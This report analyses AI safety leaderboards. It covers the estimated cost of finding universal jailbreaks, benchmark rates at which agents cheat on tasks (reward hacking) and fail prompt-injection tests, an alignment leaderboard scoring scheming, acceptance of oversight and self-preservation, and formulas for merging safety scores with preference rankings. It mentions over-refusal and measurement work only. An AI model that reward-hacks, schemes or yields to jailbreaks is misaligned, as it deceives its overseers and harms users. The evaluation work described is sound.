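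Finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every area cost $58, and finding one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, and FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

A price can separate a model that breaks after an hour from one that breaks after a month, whereas repeated attempts left every model in Gray Swan's 2025 contest tied at 100 percent of behaviours broken. But a price can't rank the two models that withstood the attacks, and the threshold excludes near misses, such as an attack that works on 70 percent of requests, which would be very useful to a criminal.

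The estimates also assume an attacker with little skill. On some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that not all jailbreaks are equally severe and that the results aren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety.

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of known attack types that any leading model should withstand. It includes only attacks that at least one developer already defends against in its products. A model that fails therefore lacks a protection that at least one competitor already uses, though a model that passes isn't necessarily safe. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. That seems a better use for it than ranking, since a minimum standard doesn't have to distinguish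 between the best models.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is much broader. By December 2026 it had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Some benchmarks measure how often safeguards fail against requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. Others measure agent behavior, including how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks (reward hacking). Gray Swan's researchers write the tests and keep the items private.

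In the November reports, GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 1.4 percent of single attempts in the chemical test and cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. Gemini 4 Neon, third on Arena's text leaderboard that month, failed on 5.7 percent and cheated in 8.0 percent. The tracker covers 54 models on each weapons test but only 20 on reward hacking, and Gemini 4 Neon has half as many results as GPT-6.2 Astra. Combining the tracker's results into one ranking would require a rule for missing results.

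### Thirty-seven behaviours and one factor

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) presents an alignment leaderboard, published in February, that covers 37 behaviours in 904 scenarios. Most of the other tests send one prompt and assess one answer, but in this one a simulated user often pushes back over several turns. In one scenario, a user with flawed business figures claims experience at a startup accelerator, and the model passes if it maintains its criticism.

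The behaviours fall into six categories: honesty, safety, manipulation of users, robustness to attack, acceptance of human oversight, and scheming. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation from 1 to 5, with 4 or more as a pass. On 50 conversations that people also graded, its scores correlated with theirs at 0.84. But Claude and the human graders often gave different reasons for a low score, and agreed very little on which specific failures had occurred.

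Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first among the 24 models with a 90.0 percent pass rate, and Mistral Large 3 came last with 42.8 percent. Anthropic made the judge and the top two models, though Petrova and Burden tested for favouritism and found it negligible. The middle of the ranking is less certain. For example, Grok 4.1 is eighth by pass rate but would be eleventh by average score.

Petrova and Burden then asked whether the 37 behaviours measure one thing or many. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of scores that explains the most variation between models. The first mix explained 60.2 percent of the variation and the next 7.8 percent. Models that did well on one behaviour usually did well on the rest, much as people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others.

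Self-preservation was the only behaviour with a negative weight in the mix, but the weight was just −0.11, so it was probably unrelated to the others. The sample had more behaviours than models, so the pattern may not hold in a larger one. It could also arise because developers who train for one of these behaviours train for the others, or because a single judge graded everything.

### Comparing the order with Arena's

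Scores on these boards have different scales, but their ranks are comparable. Spearman's rank correlation takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, squares it and adds up the squares for all n models:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 includes 22 of the 24 models on the alignment leaderboard. Where Arena lists several versions of a model, the table uses one without extended thinking if available, and the highest-ranked if several remain. The third and fourth columns rank the 22 models against each other. Stanford HAI's HELM Safety scores are available for eight of them.

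| Model | Place on Arena | Order by votes | Order by alignment | Difference | HELM Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 | 5 | 1 | +4 | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54 | 3 | 2 | +1 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 108 | 7 | 3 | +4 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 186 | 14 | 4 | +10 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 187 | 15 | 5 | +10 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 1 | 6 | −5 | 0.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 227 | 17 | 7 | +10 | – |
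| Grok 4.1 | 69 | 4 | 8 | −4 | – |
| Kimi K2 | 140 | 10 | 9 | +1 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 131 | 8 | 10 | −2 | – |
| Qwen3 235B | 136 | 9 | 11 | −2 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 236 | 19 | 12 | +7 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 2 | 13 | −11 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 6 | 14 | −8 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 161 | 11 | 15 | −4 | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 260 | 21 | 16 | +5 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 174 | 13 | 17 | −4 | – |
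| Llama 3.1 405B | 252 | 20 | 18 | +2 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 32B | 234 | 18 | 19 | −1 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 274 | 22 | 20 | +2 | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 164 | 12 | 21 | −9 | – |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 221 | 16 | 22 | −6 | – |

The squared differences add up to 800, so rho is 1 − 4,800 / 10,626, or 0.55. The two rankings are clearly related, but a model can easily be near the top of one and in the middle of the other.

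The model versions and dates don't match exactly. Petrova and Burden's table lists models by name alone, while Arena separates thinking settings and has only high-effort versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. Other ways of choosing between versions give a rho of up to 0.58. The boards are also nine months apart. Arena's *Leaderboard Overview*, from the first half of 2026, is closer in time to the alignment leaderboard and gives a rho of 0.48 for 20 models. That set has no Qwen models but includes Mistral Large 3, which ranks tenth of the 20 by votes and last on alignment.

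Every Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta model in the table ranks higher on alignment than on votes, and every Google, Mistral and Alibaba model ranks lower. Some movement between the rankings is inevitable, because the model in first place can only fall and the one in last place can only rise. But gpt-oss-120b and Claude Sonnet 4 both rose ten places from the middle or lower half, while Mistral Medium 3.1 fell nine. Random errors would move models from the same developer in both directions, so the differences probably reflect how each company trains its models.

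### Whether the safety boards agree with each other

Stanford also runs AIR-Bench, a fixed set of prompts about risks named in government regulations and AI companies' policies. It separates models much better than HELM Safety. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), GPT-5 scored 0.93 and Grok-4 0.40. The table gives rank correlations between the leaderboards, with a rough 95 percent range for each. The comparison of HELM Safety with Arena covers models released in 2025.

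| Rankings compared | Models | Rank correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena and the alignment leaderboard | 22 | 0.55 | 0.15 to 0.79 |
| Arena and HELM Safety | 20 | 0.55 | 0.13 to 0.80 |
| Arena and AIR-Bench | 8 | 0.64 | −0.14 to 0.93 |
| HELM Safety and the alignment leaderboard | 8 | 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.96 |
| HELM Safety and AIR-Bench | 8 | 1.00 | – |

HELM Safety and AIR-Bench ranked all eight models in the same order, which would happen by chance about once in 40,000 times. But the two leaderboards aren't very independent, because the same university runs both and both send models fixed prompts in a similar way.

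The agreement between HELM Safety and the alignment leaderboard is a better test, but it is less impressive than it looks. On the same eight models, the alignment leaderboard's correlation with Arena is 0.79, so there is no sign here that it is closer to another safety leaderboard than to a popularity ranking. HELM Safety's correlation with Arena is lower, at 0.41, but with eight models, a large shift in one model's rank can change any of these figures a lot.

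The boards agree more on which developers do well. OpenAI and Anthropic models lead on HELM Safety, AIR-Bench, the alignment leaderboard and FAR.AI's board, and Gemini models usually rank lower. Otherwise, a model's results depend on the kind of harm tested. Kimi K2 tied for the best HELM Safety score of any 2025 model, at 0.98, but in Gray Swan's 2026 prompt injection contest, attacks on it succeeded at nearly five times the per-chat rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0.97 on HELM Safety.

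### Capability, noise or a different quality

One reason boards might agree is that they all partly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this in *Safetywashing* (2024) by comparing models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of general capability built from ordinary benchmarks. Many of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, including TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as a safer one, which the paper calls safetywashing. However, more capable models tended to score worse on MACHIAVELLI, which tests for unethical behaviour in text games.

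Later results are mixed. MASK, a test of whether models lie, found no correlation between honesty and capability. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between their general alignment factor and an index of capability across 19 models. This means capability accounts for about half the variation in alignment scores, though with so few models the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to three-quarters.

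Capability could explain all the agreement between the alignment leaderboard and Arena. If two rankings have nothing in common except that both track capability, the correlation between them is roughly the product of their correlations with capability. If Arena's were 0.76, the expected correlation would be 0.72 × 0.76, or about 0.55, which matches the figure for the 22 models. The 0.76 is an assumption, but a plausible one, since people tend to prefer more capable models. In that case, voters may not reward anything the alignment leaderboard measures beyond capability.

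Noise is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement. Random error limits the correlation between two measures of the same quality to the square root of the product of their reliabilities, where reliability is the share of variation that isn't random. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes per model, and the 22 models are spread over 250 places, so its reliability here should be close to 1. For noise alone to produce a correlation of 0.55, the alignment leaderboard's reliability would have to be about 0.3. Petrova and Burden put its internal consistency at 0.98, and 78 percent of the pairs of models on it differ by more than chance would explain. Using a single judge may have inflated that consistency, but probably not by enough for the true reliability to be 0.3.

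The two rankings almost certainly measure different qualities, but how different is less certain. The range of 0.15 to 0.79 is consistent with a safety board that would reorder a preference ranking almost completely, or with one that would move most models by only a few places. Narrowing the range would require testing more models on the same boards, in the same versions and in the same month.

### Private items and who pays

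A developer can raise its model's score on a public test by training on the questions, whether deliberately or by accident. HELM Safety's five tests are all public, and Petrova and Burden released all 904 of their scenarios so that others could check the results. For each language, MLCommons provides 12,000 public AILuminate prompts for practice and keeps another 12,000 hidden for the official test. This split also makes such training detectable. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that breaks the rules on 2 percent of the practice prompts and 4 percent of the hidden ones was almost certainly trained on the practice set.

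FAR.AI held some of its attacks back, and Gray Swan keeps all of its benchmark items private. Developers can't download private items, but outsiders have to trust that the items are fair. Testing a closed model through its developer's API also sends the prompts to the developer, so it helps to replace them regularly. Gray Swan draws new attacks from its public contests, of which it has run 19 since September 2024. But a model's score can change when the test does, so a leaderboard that replaces its items should rerun older models on the new ones.

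Funding is a bigger concern for some boards than for others. Stanford runs HELM as a university project. MLCommons' members include companies whose models it grades. FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but it also does red teaming for leading AI companies. Prolific, where Petrova and Burden work, recruits people for research studies and doesn't sell a model.

Gray Swan has the most obvious conflict of interest. In *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, it offers developers of leading models evaluations rigorous enough to cite in the documents they publish with a model. Its tracker also ranks models from such developers. On 2 December it added prompt injection results for a model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so it appears to be scoring one of its own products. The tracker has a published independence policy, and nothing suggests that a customer has received a better score. But because the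 test questions are private, nobody outside the company can rerun the tests. An independent auditor with access to the questions could check a sample of the results without making them public.

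## Formulas for combining safety with preference or capability

Arena's vote ranking and the alignment leaderboard agree only loosely, so anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide how much weight to give each. A leaderboard can compute the two scores separately and then combine them, or it can build safety into the rating by changing which votes it counts or how it fits ratings to them.

### Four ways to average

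Let x be a model's safety score and y its capability or preference score, both between 0 and 1. The usual candidates are:

- Average: (x + y) / 2
- Root mean square: sqrt((x² + y²) / 2)
- Geometric mean: sqrt(x × y)
- Distance to the ideal point: 1 − sqrt(((1 − x)² + (1 − y)²) / 2)

The fourth formula measures how far a model is from a perfect score on both axes. Libra-Leaderboard, which LibrAI runs alongside its Safety Arena, uses it.

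Take model P, with safety 0.95 and capability 0.70, and model Q, with safety 0.75 and capability 0.90.

| Formula | P | Q | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.825 | 0.825 | tie |
| Root mean square | 0.834 | 0.828 | P |
| Geometric mean | 0.815 | 0.822 | Q |
| Distance to the ideal point | 0.785 | 0.810 | Q |

To see why they disagree, write m for a model's average and d for half the gap between its two scores. Both models have m = 0.825, while d is 0.125 for P and 0.075 for Q. The formulas then become:

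- Root mean square: sqrt(m² + d²)
- Geometric mean: sqrt(m² − d²)
- Distance to the ideal point: 1 − sqrt((1 − m)² + d²)

The root mean square raises a lopsided model's score, while the geometric mean and the distance formula lower it. The size of the reduction also depends on how good the model is. When m is 0.5, the geometric mean and the distance formula subtract almost the same amount for a given gap. At P's level, the geometric mean subtracts about 0.01 and the distance formula about 0.04, so the distance formula penalizes lopsided models most near the top of the board.

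All four formulas treat safety and capability interchangeably, so a model with safety 0.70 and capability 0.95 would tie with P under each. Q beats P under the distance formula because its scores are closer together, even though it is less safe.

### Libra-Leaderboard's choice

Libra-Leaderboard's first ranking tested 26 models on 57 safety datasets. These cover openly risky prompts, disguised attacks, attempts to override a model's standing instructions, and harmless prompts that test for over-refusal. LibrAI planned to test on a new sample of datasets every quarter and publish the previous round's questions, so that developers couldn't train on the current ones.

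Li and colleagues compared three of the four formulas, leaving out the geometric mean. They rejected the average because it rewards raising only one score as much as improving both. They rejected the root mean square because a model can still get a high score by improving on one axis at the expense of the other. They argue that the distance formula reflects how well developers have cultivated safety and capability together. Haonan Li went further, telling MBZUAI that the goal for models should be to reduce the gap between the two.

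The formula doesn't reward closing the gap for its own sake, which a developer could do by making a safe model less safe. If P's safety fell to 0.70, the gap would vanish, but its combined score would drop from 0.785 to 0.700. Raising safety or capability always raises the combined score, by an amount that depends on the model's current scores. For small changes, a point of safety is worth (1 − x) / (1 − y) points of capability, which is one-sixth of a point for P and 2.5 points for Q.

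Under this formula, safety improvements to an already very safe model barely change its overall score. Suppose the safety score is the share of harmful requests a model handles properly, and P's developer raises it from 0.95 to 0.99. Harmful answers fall by four-fifths, but P's overall score rises by only 0.003, the same gain as raising capability from 0.700 to 0.704. The formula does not suit someone who thinks the last few percent of harmful answers matter most.

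The combined score also depends on which datasets go into x. The paper's list marks only two of the 57 datasets as tests of over-refusal, so they make up 3.5 percent of the safety score if every dataset counts equally. The list classifies XSTest under risky prompts, although it includes harmless ones. The list also includes TruthfulQA, whose scores the study of safetywashing found to correlate closely with general capability, so a combined score that uses it under safety partly counts capability twice.

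### Ratings without a zero or a top

All these formulas need both scores on the same scale, but Arena ratings have no fixed zero or maximum. Adding 300 points to every rating wouldn't change any predicted win rate, but it would change a geometric mean. The distance formula also needs a perfect score, which doesn't exist for Arena ratings.

A leaderboard could rescale its ratings so that its lowest model gets 0 and its highest gets 1, then average each model's rescaled rating with its safety score. Removing weak models could then reverse the order of two others. Suppose the ratings run from 1,100 to 1,500, model X is rated 1,500 with safety 0.80, and model Y is rated 1,460 with safety 0.92. Y's rescaled rating is 0.90, so Y leads X by 0.91 to 0.90 on average. If the site removes its weakest models and the range becomes 1,300 to 1,500, Y's rescaled rating falls to 0.80 and X leads by 0.90 to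 0.86, although neither model has changed.

Converting each rating into an expected win rate against one fixed reference model avoids this, but the result then depends on the choice of reference. X and Y would win 64 and 59 percent of battles against a model rated 1,400, but 95 and 93 percent against one rated 1,000. With the lower-rated reference, preference would have almost no effect on the result.

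Equal weights can also give safety and capability unequal influence if one score varies more than the other. Most recent models score between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety. If their capability scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.90, safety could change a model's average by at most 0.04, and capability could change it by up to 0.20.

Enkrypt AI's *LLM Safety Leaderboard* divides a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by a risk score, the average percentage of successful attacks across its tests. If P's risk is 5 percent and Q's is 25, P gets 0.70 / 0.05 = 14 and Q gets 0.90 / 0.25 = 3.6. The ratio strongly favours safety, but it is unstable for models with very low risk and undefined at zero risk. Cutting risk from 2 percent to 1 doubles the score, and a grader that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers could cancel that gain.

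### Putting harmful requests into the vote pool

An arena could instead leave its formula alone and add battles on harmful requests to the votes. If A beats B in 60 percent of ordinary battles and 20 percent of harmful-request battles, and harmful requests make up a share h of the votes, then A's overall win rate is

0.60 × (1 − h) + 0.20 × h = 0.60 − 0.40h

which reaches 50 percent when h is a quarter. Beyond that, B ranks higher.

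| Share of harmful-request battles | A's win rate | A's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | +70 |
| 3% | 58.8% | +62 |
| 10% | 56% | +42 |
| 25% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 40% | −70 |

The 3 percent row matches the share of requests that a moderation tool flagged in the early Chatbot Arena data. Nobody chose that figure, and the mix changes, since the votes that Arena began counting in May 2026 came with longer, harder prompts and more coding. An arena that set h would openly choose a mix that its traffic now determines, though no value of h is obviously right.

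Collecting enough harmful-request battles could take a long time. Arena could instead reweight the votes, as it already does for models that it shows more often. To make 3 percent of the votes count as 25 percent, each harmful-request vote needs a weight of about 11. A thousand votes weighted this way give only about as much precision as 375 unweighted votes, so the margin of error on a win rate grows from 3 percentage points to 5.

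The bigger difficulty is that the result depends on who votes. In the example, A loses 80 percent of the harmful-request battles only if the judges prefer the safer answer. Pasch found that refusals won 11 percent of the time even on flagged prompts. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), a study of seven preference datasets, found that LMArena's users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that votes in general arena data don't actively favour less harmful answers. If the visitors who typed the harmful requests also judged the answers, A might win most of those battles too, and adding more such battles would raise the rating of the more harmful model. Mixing in harmful-request battles therefore works only if separate judges vote on them.

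### A refusal term in the fit

Arena can also make a correction within the fit that estimates model strengths. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) describes how this works for style. The fit estimates a strength for each model and a coefficient for each feature of the answers, such as length. The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens give 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33. The part of a win that the features explain then doesn't count towards the model's strength.

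A refusal term would go in the same way:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA − γz)/400))

Here z is 1 if only A refuses, −1 if only B refuses, and 0 otherwise. The fit would estimate γ, the effect of a refusal on a model's rating in that battle, in points. In Pasch's data, ethical refusals scored 28.5 percent, counting a tie as half a win, which suggests a γ of about −160. A refusing model is then expected to lose, so a loss hardly lowers its rating. A model that refuses three more prompts in every hundred would regain about 3 percent of 160 points, or the five points it lost through those refusals.

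The term gives wrong refusals as much credit as right ones, and about 70 percent of the credit would go to refusals of prompts that the moderation tool didn't flag. An arena could fit separate terms for refusals of flagged and unflagged prompts, and remove only the penalty for refusing flagged prompts from the ratings. The three extra refusals would then restore perhaps one and a half points instead of five. This approach relies heavily on the moderation tool flagging the right prompts.

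Even a perfect version would only remove the penalty for correct refusals. Refusing to write the phishing message wouldn't score higher than writing it, and when both models write it, z is 0 and the harm still cancels out. To reward a refusal, someone would have to set γ by hand.

Arena's correction for position is much easier to defend than a correction for refusals would be. Whether an answer appears on the left or right of the screen has nothing to do with its quality, so nobody loses anything when the fit removes the advantage. A refusal, however, is part of what the model did. *RSI Arena* notes that with style terms in the fit, the ratings predict battles in which the two answers don't differ in style. With a refusal term, they would likewise predict battles in which both models refuse or neither does, so they would not reflect the experience of a user who is often refused.

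No one appears to have published a Bradley-Terry leaderboard with a refusal term. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang mention "common words associated with refusal" as a possible feature but did not fit it. Arena later added terms for emoji and emotional tone, but its changelog lists no refusal term up to 26 October 2026. *Search Arena* (2025) used the same technique to add citation features, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) used it to control for length, formatting and loading time.

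The closest work is Kireyev and Vitorino's *User preferences for large language model refusals* (2025). They used LMArena votes to model which answer people choose when some LLMs may refuse, but their aim was to study market share rather than to correct a leaderboard. They found that proprietary models give better answers but refuse more, which lets weaker open models compete for risky prompts. Adding a refusal term to the rankings would therefore probably help proprietary models most.

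Cost is probably not why nobody has done it. Kireyev labelled refusals with a language model for about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations. At that price, labelling both answers in all 9.2 million of Arena's text votes would cost about $5,500. Some labels would be wrong, since Kireyev's two graders disagreed on 11 percent of answers.

Controls like these can move models many places in a ranking. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) fitted 13 features of formatting, length and language to 127,092 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. Comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking was a better measure of capability. The features overlapped so much that the estimated effects of headers and lists each shrank by about 60 percent when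 the other formatting features were added. Refusals are usually short and plain, so a length term probably gives them some credit already, and a refusal term added beside it would be hard to interpret.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. Arena seems to have gone further with style by making the adjusted ranking its default, although its founders had earlier worried about putting their own opinions into it. In August 2025 Arena announced, apparently as an exception, that its search leaderboard would default to the raw ranking while it studied style effects there.

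### Floors, weights and frontiers

A leaderboard can avoid trading safety against capability by setting a minimum safety score. A minimum of 0.80 removes Q and keeps P, regardless of their capability. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards works this way. An arena could apply a minimum and then rank the remaining models by votes. A model that refuses everything would pass a minimum based on harmful requests, but voters would rank it at the bottom.

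A safety floor can exclude an acceptable model by chance. With a floor of 0.80 and a 400-prompt test, a model with a true safety rate of 0.82 would fail about one time in seven. A leaderboard can reduce this problem by excluding only models that are clearly below the floor. Developers also gain nothing from safety above the floor, and because voters punish refusals, developers have some reason to let safety fall towards it. Separate floors for each kind of harm would catch weaknesses that an average hides. For example, Libra's top-ranked model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did well on most tasks but struggled on a test in which attackers try to extract protected text from the model's instructions.

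Another option is to let each reader choose the weight w:

score = w × safety + (1 − w) × capability

P gets 0.70 + 0.25w and Q gets 0.90 − 0.15w, so P leads whenever w is above one half. Publishing that crossover point would be more useful than publishing either score, because readers could see how much weight they would have to give safety to change their choice. Libra already lets visitors sort by any single metric, which amounts to setting w to 0 or 1. A publisher's weights can be arbitrary. In another of its scores, Enkrypt AI weights ten security risks from 10 down to 1 by their position in a published list, so the first counts ten times as much as the last.

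Finally, a leaderboard can plot safety on one axis and capability on the other and publish no combined score. The models worth considering are on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model beats them on both axes. P and Q are both on it, as is a third model, T, with safety 0.84 and capability 0.79. Libra's formula ranks T first, with 0.813. A reader who sets w with a slider would never see T ranked first, because P beats it whenever w is above 0.45 and Q beats it whenever w is below 0.55, but a reader of the chart can easily see that T is a reasonable compromise.

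Of the 22 models on both Arena's text leaderboard and the alignment leaderboard, only Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are on the frontier. Each of the other 19 ranks below at least one of these three on both boards. The safety score also has to count answers to harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would always be on the frontier.

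## The case for and against one headline rating

A leaderboard operator has to decide whether to measure safety, whether to show the result beside the headline rating, and whether to include it in that rating. People who argue about a single score often treat these as one decision, so they present a good reason for measuring harm as a reason for including it in the rating.

Statisticians who rank countries have had the same dispute. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is a guide to building single scores for things like competitiveness or sustainable development, and it describes two schools. Aggregators think a single score can capture something real and will get the attention of journalists and policymakers. Non-aggregators would publish a good set of separate indicators without combining them,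 because they think the weights in any combined score are arbitrary. Both schools want the measurements, and the dispute over AI rankings is likewise mostly about how to display measurements and whether to combine them.

### Arena's merged rating for truth

The closest precedent for merging harmlessness into a preference ranking is the factuality rating that Arena launched in July 2026. Arena samples battles at random, extracts the claims in each answer that a web search could check, and has search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average wins the factuality comparison, and a bigger gap makes for a stronger win. Arena then fits one set of ratings to the votes and the factuality results together. Leaving out a small technical penalty, it looks for the ratings that minimise

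(1 − w) × error on votes + w × error on factuality

where w is the factuality weight, set at 25 percent. With only two models, and with each error averaged over its own battles, the fitted win rate is simply 0.75 times the share of votes won plus 0.25 times the share of factuality comparisons won. A model that wins 55 percent of the votes and 30 percent of the factuality comparisons ends up at 48.75 percent, just behind its rival.

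In a factuality comparison, an answer with no checkable claims ties with one whose claims are true overall and beats one whose claims are false. If neither answer makes a checkable claim, only the vote counts. The same rule would work well for harm. A refusal would tie with a harmless answer and beat a harmful one, a distinction that a refusal term in the vote formula can't make. Voters would still penalize needless refusals, just as Arena relies on them to penalize models that avoid making claims.

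Harmful requests are much rarer than factual claims, though. Arena found a checkable claim in 76 percent of text battles, while its moderation tool flagged 3 percent of early requests. If safety had a weight of 25 percent, each safety verdict would count far more than a vote, so grading errors would matter a lot. Arena probably has enough data to try including safety. If 3 percent of its 9.2 million text votes involved harmful requests, that would be about 277,000 battles, roughly twice the 130,000 text battles it checked for factuality.

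Arena has not added even factuality to its headline rating. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), the standard leaderboard ranks on preference alone, and readers have to turn on the merged rating in the filters.

### Why people want safety in the first number

Developers, buyers and journalists act on the first number they see, so they can easily ignore a safety ranking on another page. Li and colleagues built Libra-Leaderboard partly because they think leaderboards steer how developers improve their models and most overlook safety.

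Developers compete for the top place on Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that an experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a new version of GPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another Gemini model took the lead a day later. Including safety in the rating might turn some of their effort towards it.

The best reply is that a separate number can also attract competition if it appears where buyers look. *The missing column*, a 2026 essay by fargento, proposes adding an alignment figure to the headline table in every AI model's launch announcement. The table for Claude Opus 4.7 compared it with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding and other agent tasks, while the alignment chart came further down and included only Anthropic's own models. The essay argues that if these tables included an alignment figure, developers would start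 asking about it, researchers would race to build a better version, and AI companies would compete on it.

One argument for showing capability and alignment side by side is that a buyer can then choose a slightly weaker but more trustworthy model, as fargento would. With a merged score, its designer makes that choice for them.

There is some evidence that showing safety scores separately works. The prompt injection results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 compared it with models from OpenAI and Meta without merging the scores into one rating. But Claude had by far the lowest attack success rates, and a company whose model did badly would have had less reason to publish. Fargento suspects that fear of looking bad is why rankings lack a harmlessness column. An independent leaderboard takes the decision to publish away from the developer, whether or not it merges the scores.

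A stronger argument for merging is that voters penalise refusals even on flagged prompts, so a developer that trains a model to decline a phishing request loses points in a vote-based headline rating. A separate harmlessness score on another page does not restore those points. Arena's factuality rating shows that a merged component can change models' standings. Most of the models at the top of the vote ranking lost points as the factuality weight rose, while OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or held steady.

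However, the grader would determine how much credit a model gets for refusing, and AI judges have tended to reward refusals more than people do. A merged rating could therefore replace the voters' bias with the grader's. That risk seems worth taking only if people have checked the grader's verdicts on each model.

Li and colleagues also defend merging by arguing that a good formula rewards balance. The OECD's analysis of formulas partly supports this. A geometric mean gives a country more incentive to improve its weakest areas than a plain average does, because improvements there raise its score the most. Libra's distance formula has a similar effect, though not for models that are already very safe. But there is no published evidence that any developer has changed a model to climb Libra's ranking.

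### Who sets the weights

Opponents of a merged score mainly object that it presents somebody's values as a measurement. The OECD agrees that weights are "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them. Chatbot Arena's founders had a similar worry about making even a style correction the default.

But leaving safety out also means choosing a weight for it, which is zero. The OECD makes the same point about equal weights, which people often treat as no weights at all. Arena already combines signals elsewhere. Its first agent ranking averaged five, which meant deciding that they deserved equal weight.

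Arena says it chose a weight of 25 percent because this penalizes unfactual models enough to keep them from scoring high, while still respecting people's preferences. It picked the weight for the ranking it would produce, which is defensible if the publisher admits it, as Arena does. The OECD describes methods that make it clearer whose values the weights reflect. In one, each expert divides a fixed budget of points among the indicators, which works for up to about 10 or 12 of them. Another is to poll the public. An arena with millions of visitors could easily ask them how much safety should count, although most victims of fraud and other harms would not be among them.

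A component's stated weight can also misrepresent its influence on the ranking. *Ratings and Rankings*, a study of composite indicators, found that in most cases developers could not give each component its intended importance by adjusting the weights, because the components correlate with one another. If a leaderboard gives safety a stated weight of 25 percent, safety may have almost no effect on the order, or far more than a quarter of the influence.

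The OECD handbook recommends testing how much the ranking depends on such choices by recalculating the index with different indicators, scales, weights and formulas, then publishing the range of ranks each country could have. It notes that very few studies do this.

A crude headline rating is possible for the 22 models on both Arena's text leaderboard and Petrova and Burden's alignment leaderboard. The table orders these models by a weighted average of their rank by votes and their rank by alignment, and shows where five of them place.

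| Weight on alignment | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 11 | 7= | 5 | 4 |

Gemini 3 Pro comes first at any weight below a third, Claude Opus 4.5 between a third and two-thirds, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 above that. A publisher could put any of the three on top and have a respectable reason for it. The bottom is far more stable, with Llama 3.3 70B last at every weight below 75 percent. So a merged ranking of these models would be quite trustworthy about which to avoid and much less so about which is best, which is what a headline mostly tells people. (Averaging places ignores how far apart the models are, so a test on the scores themselves could come out differently.)

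### What a single number hides

The right balance between safety and usefulness depends on the job, so RedTeam Arena's creators declined to call an easily persuaded model worse. Arena makes a similar point about facts. Its fact-checking is pedantic, and it thinks people would prefer a short, fully accurate answer to a richer one that is 90 percent true only when the stakes are extremely high. Letting readers set the weight would meet this objection. Arena says its method supports that and has published charts of how scores change with the weight, but as of July 2026 the weight was fixed.

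Rare, severe failures are a harder problem. The OECD warns that a composite can hide serious failings in one area because strengths elsewhere make up for them. In a merged rating with a 25 percent weight on safety, a model that wins only 30 percent of its safety comparisons against a rival can tie that rival by winning 57 percent of the preference votes, a lead of about 47 rating points. This is true whether the safety losses involved crude jokes or weapons. Arena's method of giving bigger gaps more weight could be adapted to severity, but someone would have to decide how much worse a nerve agent recipe is than a crude joke.

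If no gain in one area should make up for a loss in another, the OECD advises against both the average and the geometric mean. It suggests methods that use only how countries rank on each indicator, so a huge lead on one can't make up for a failure on another. Those methods also ignore how bad the failure was, so a minimum safety score is a better choice for severe harms.

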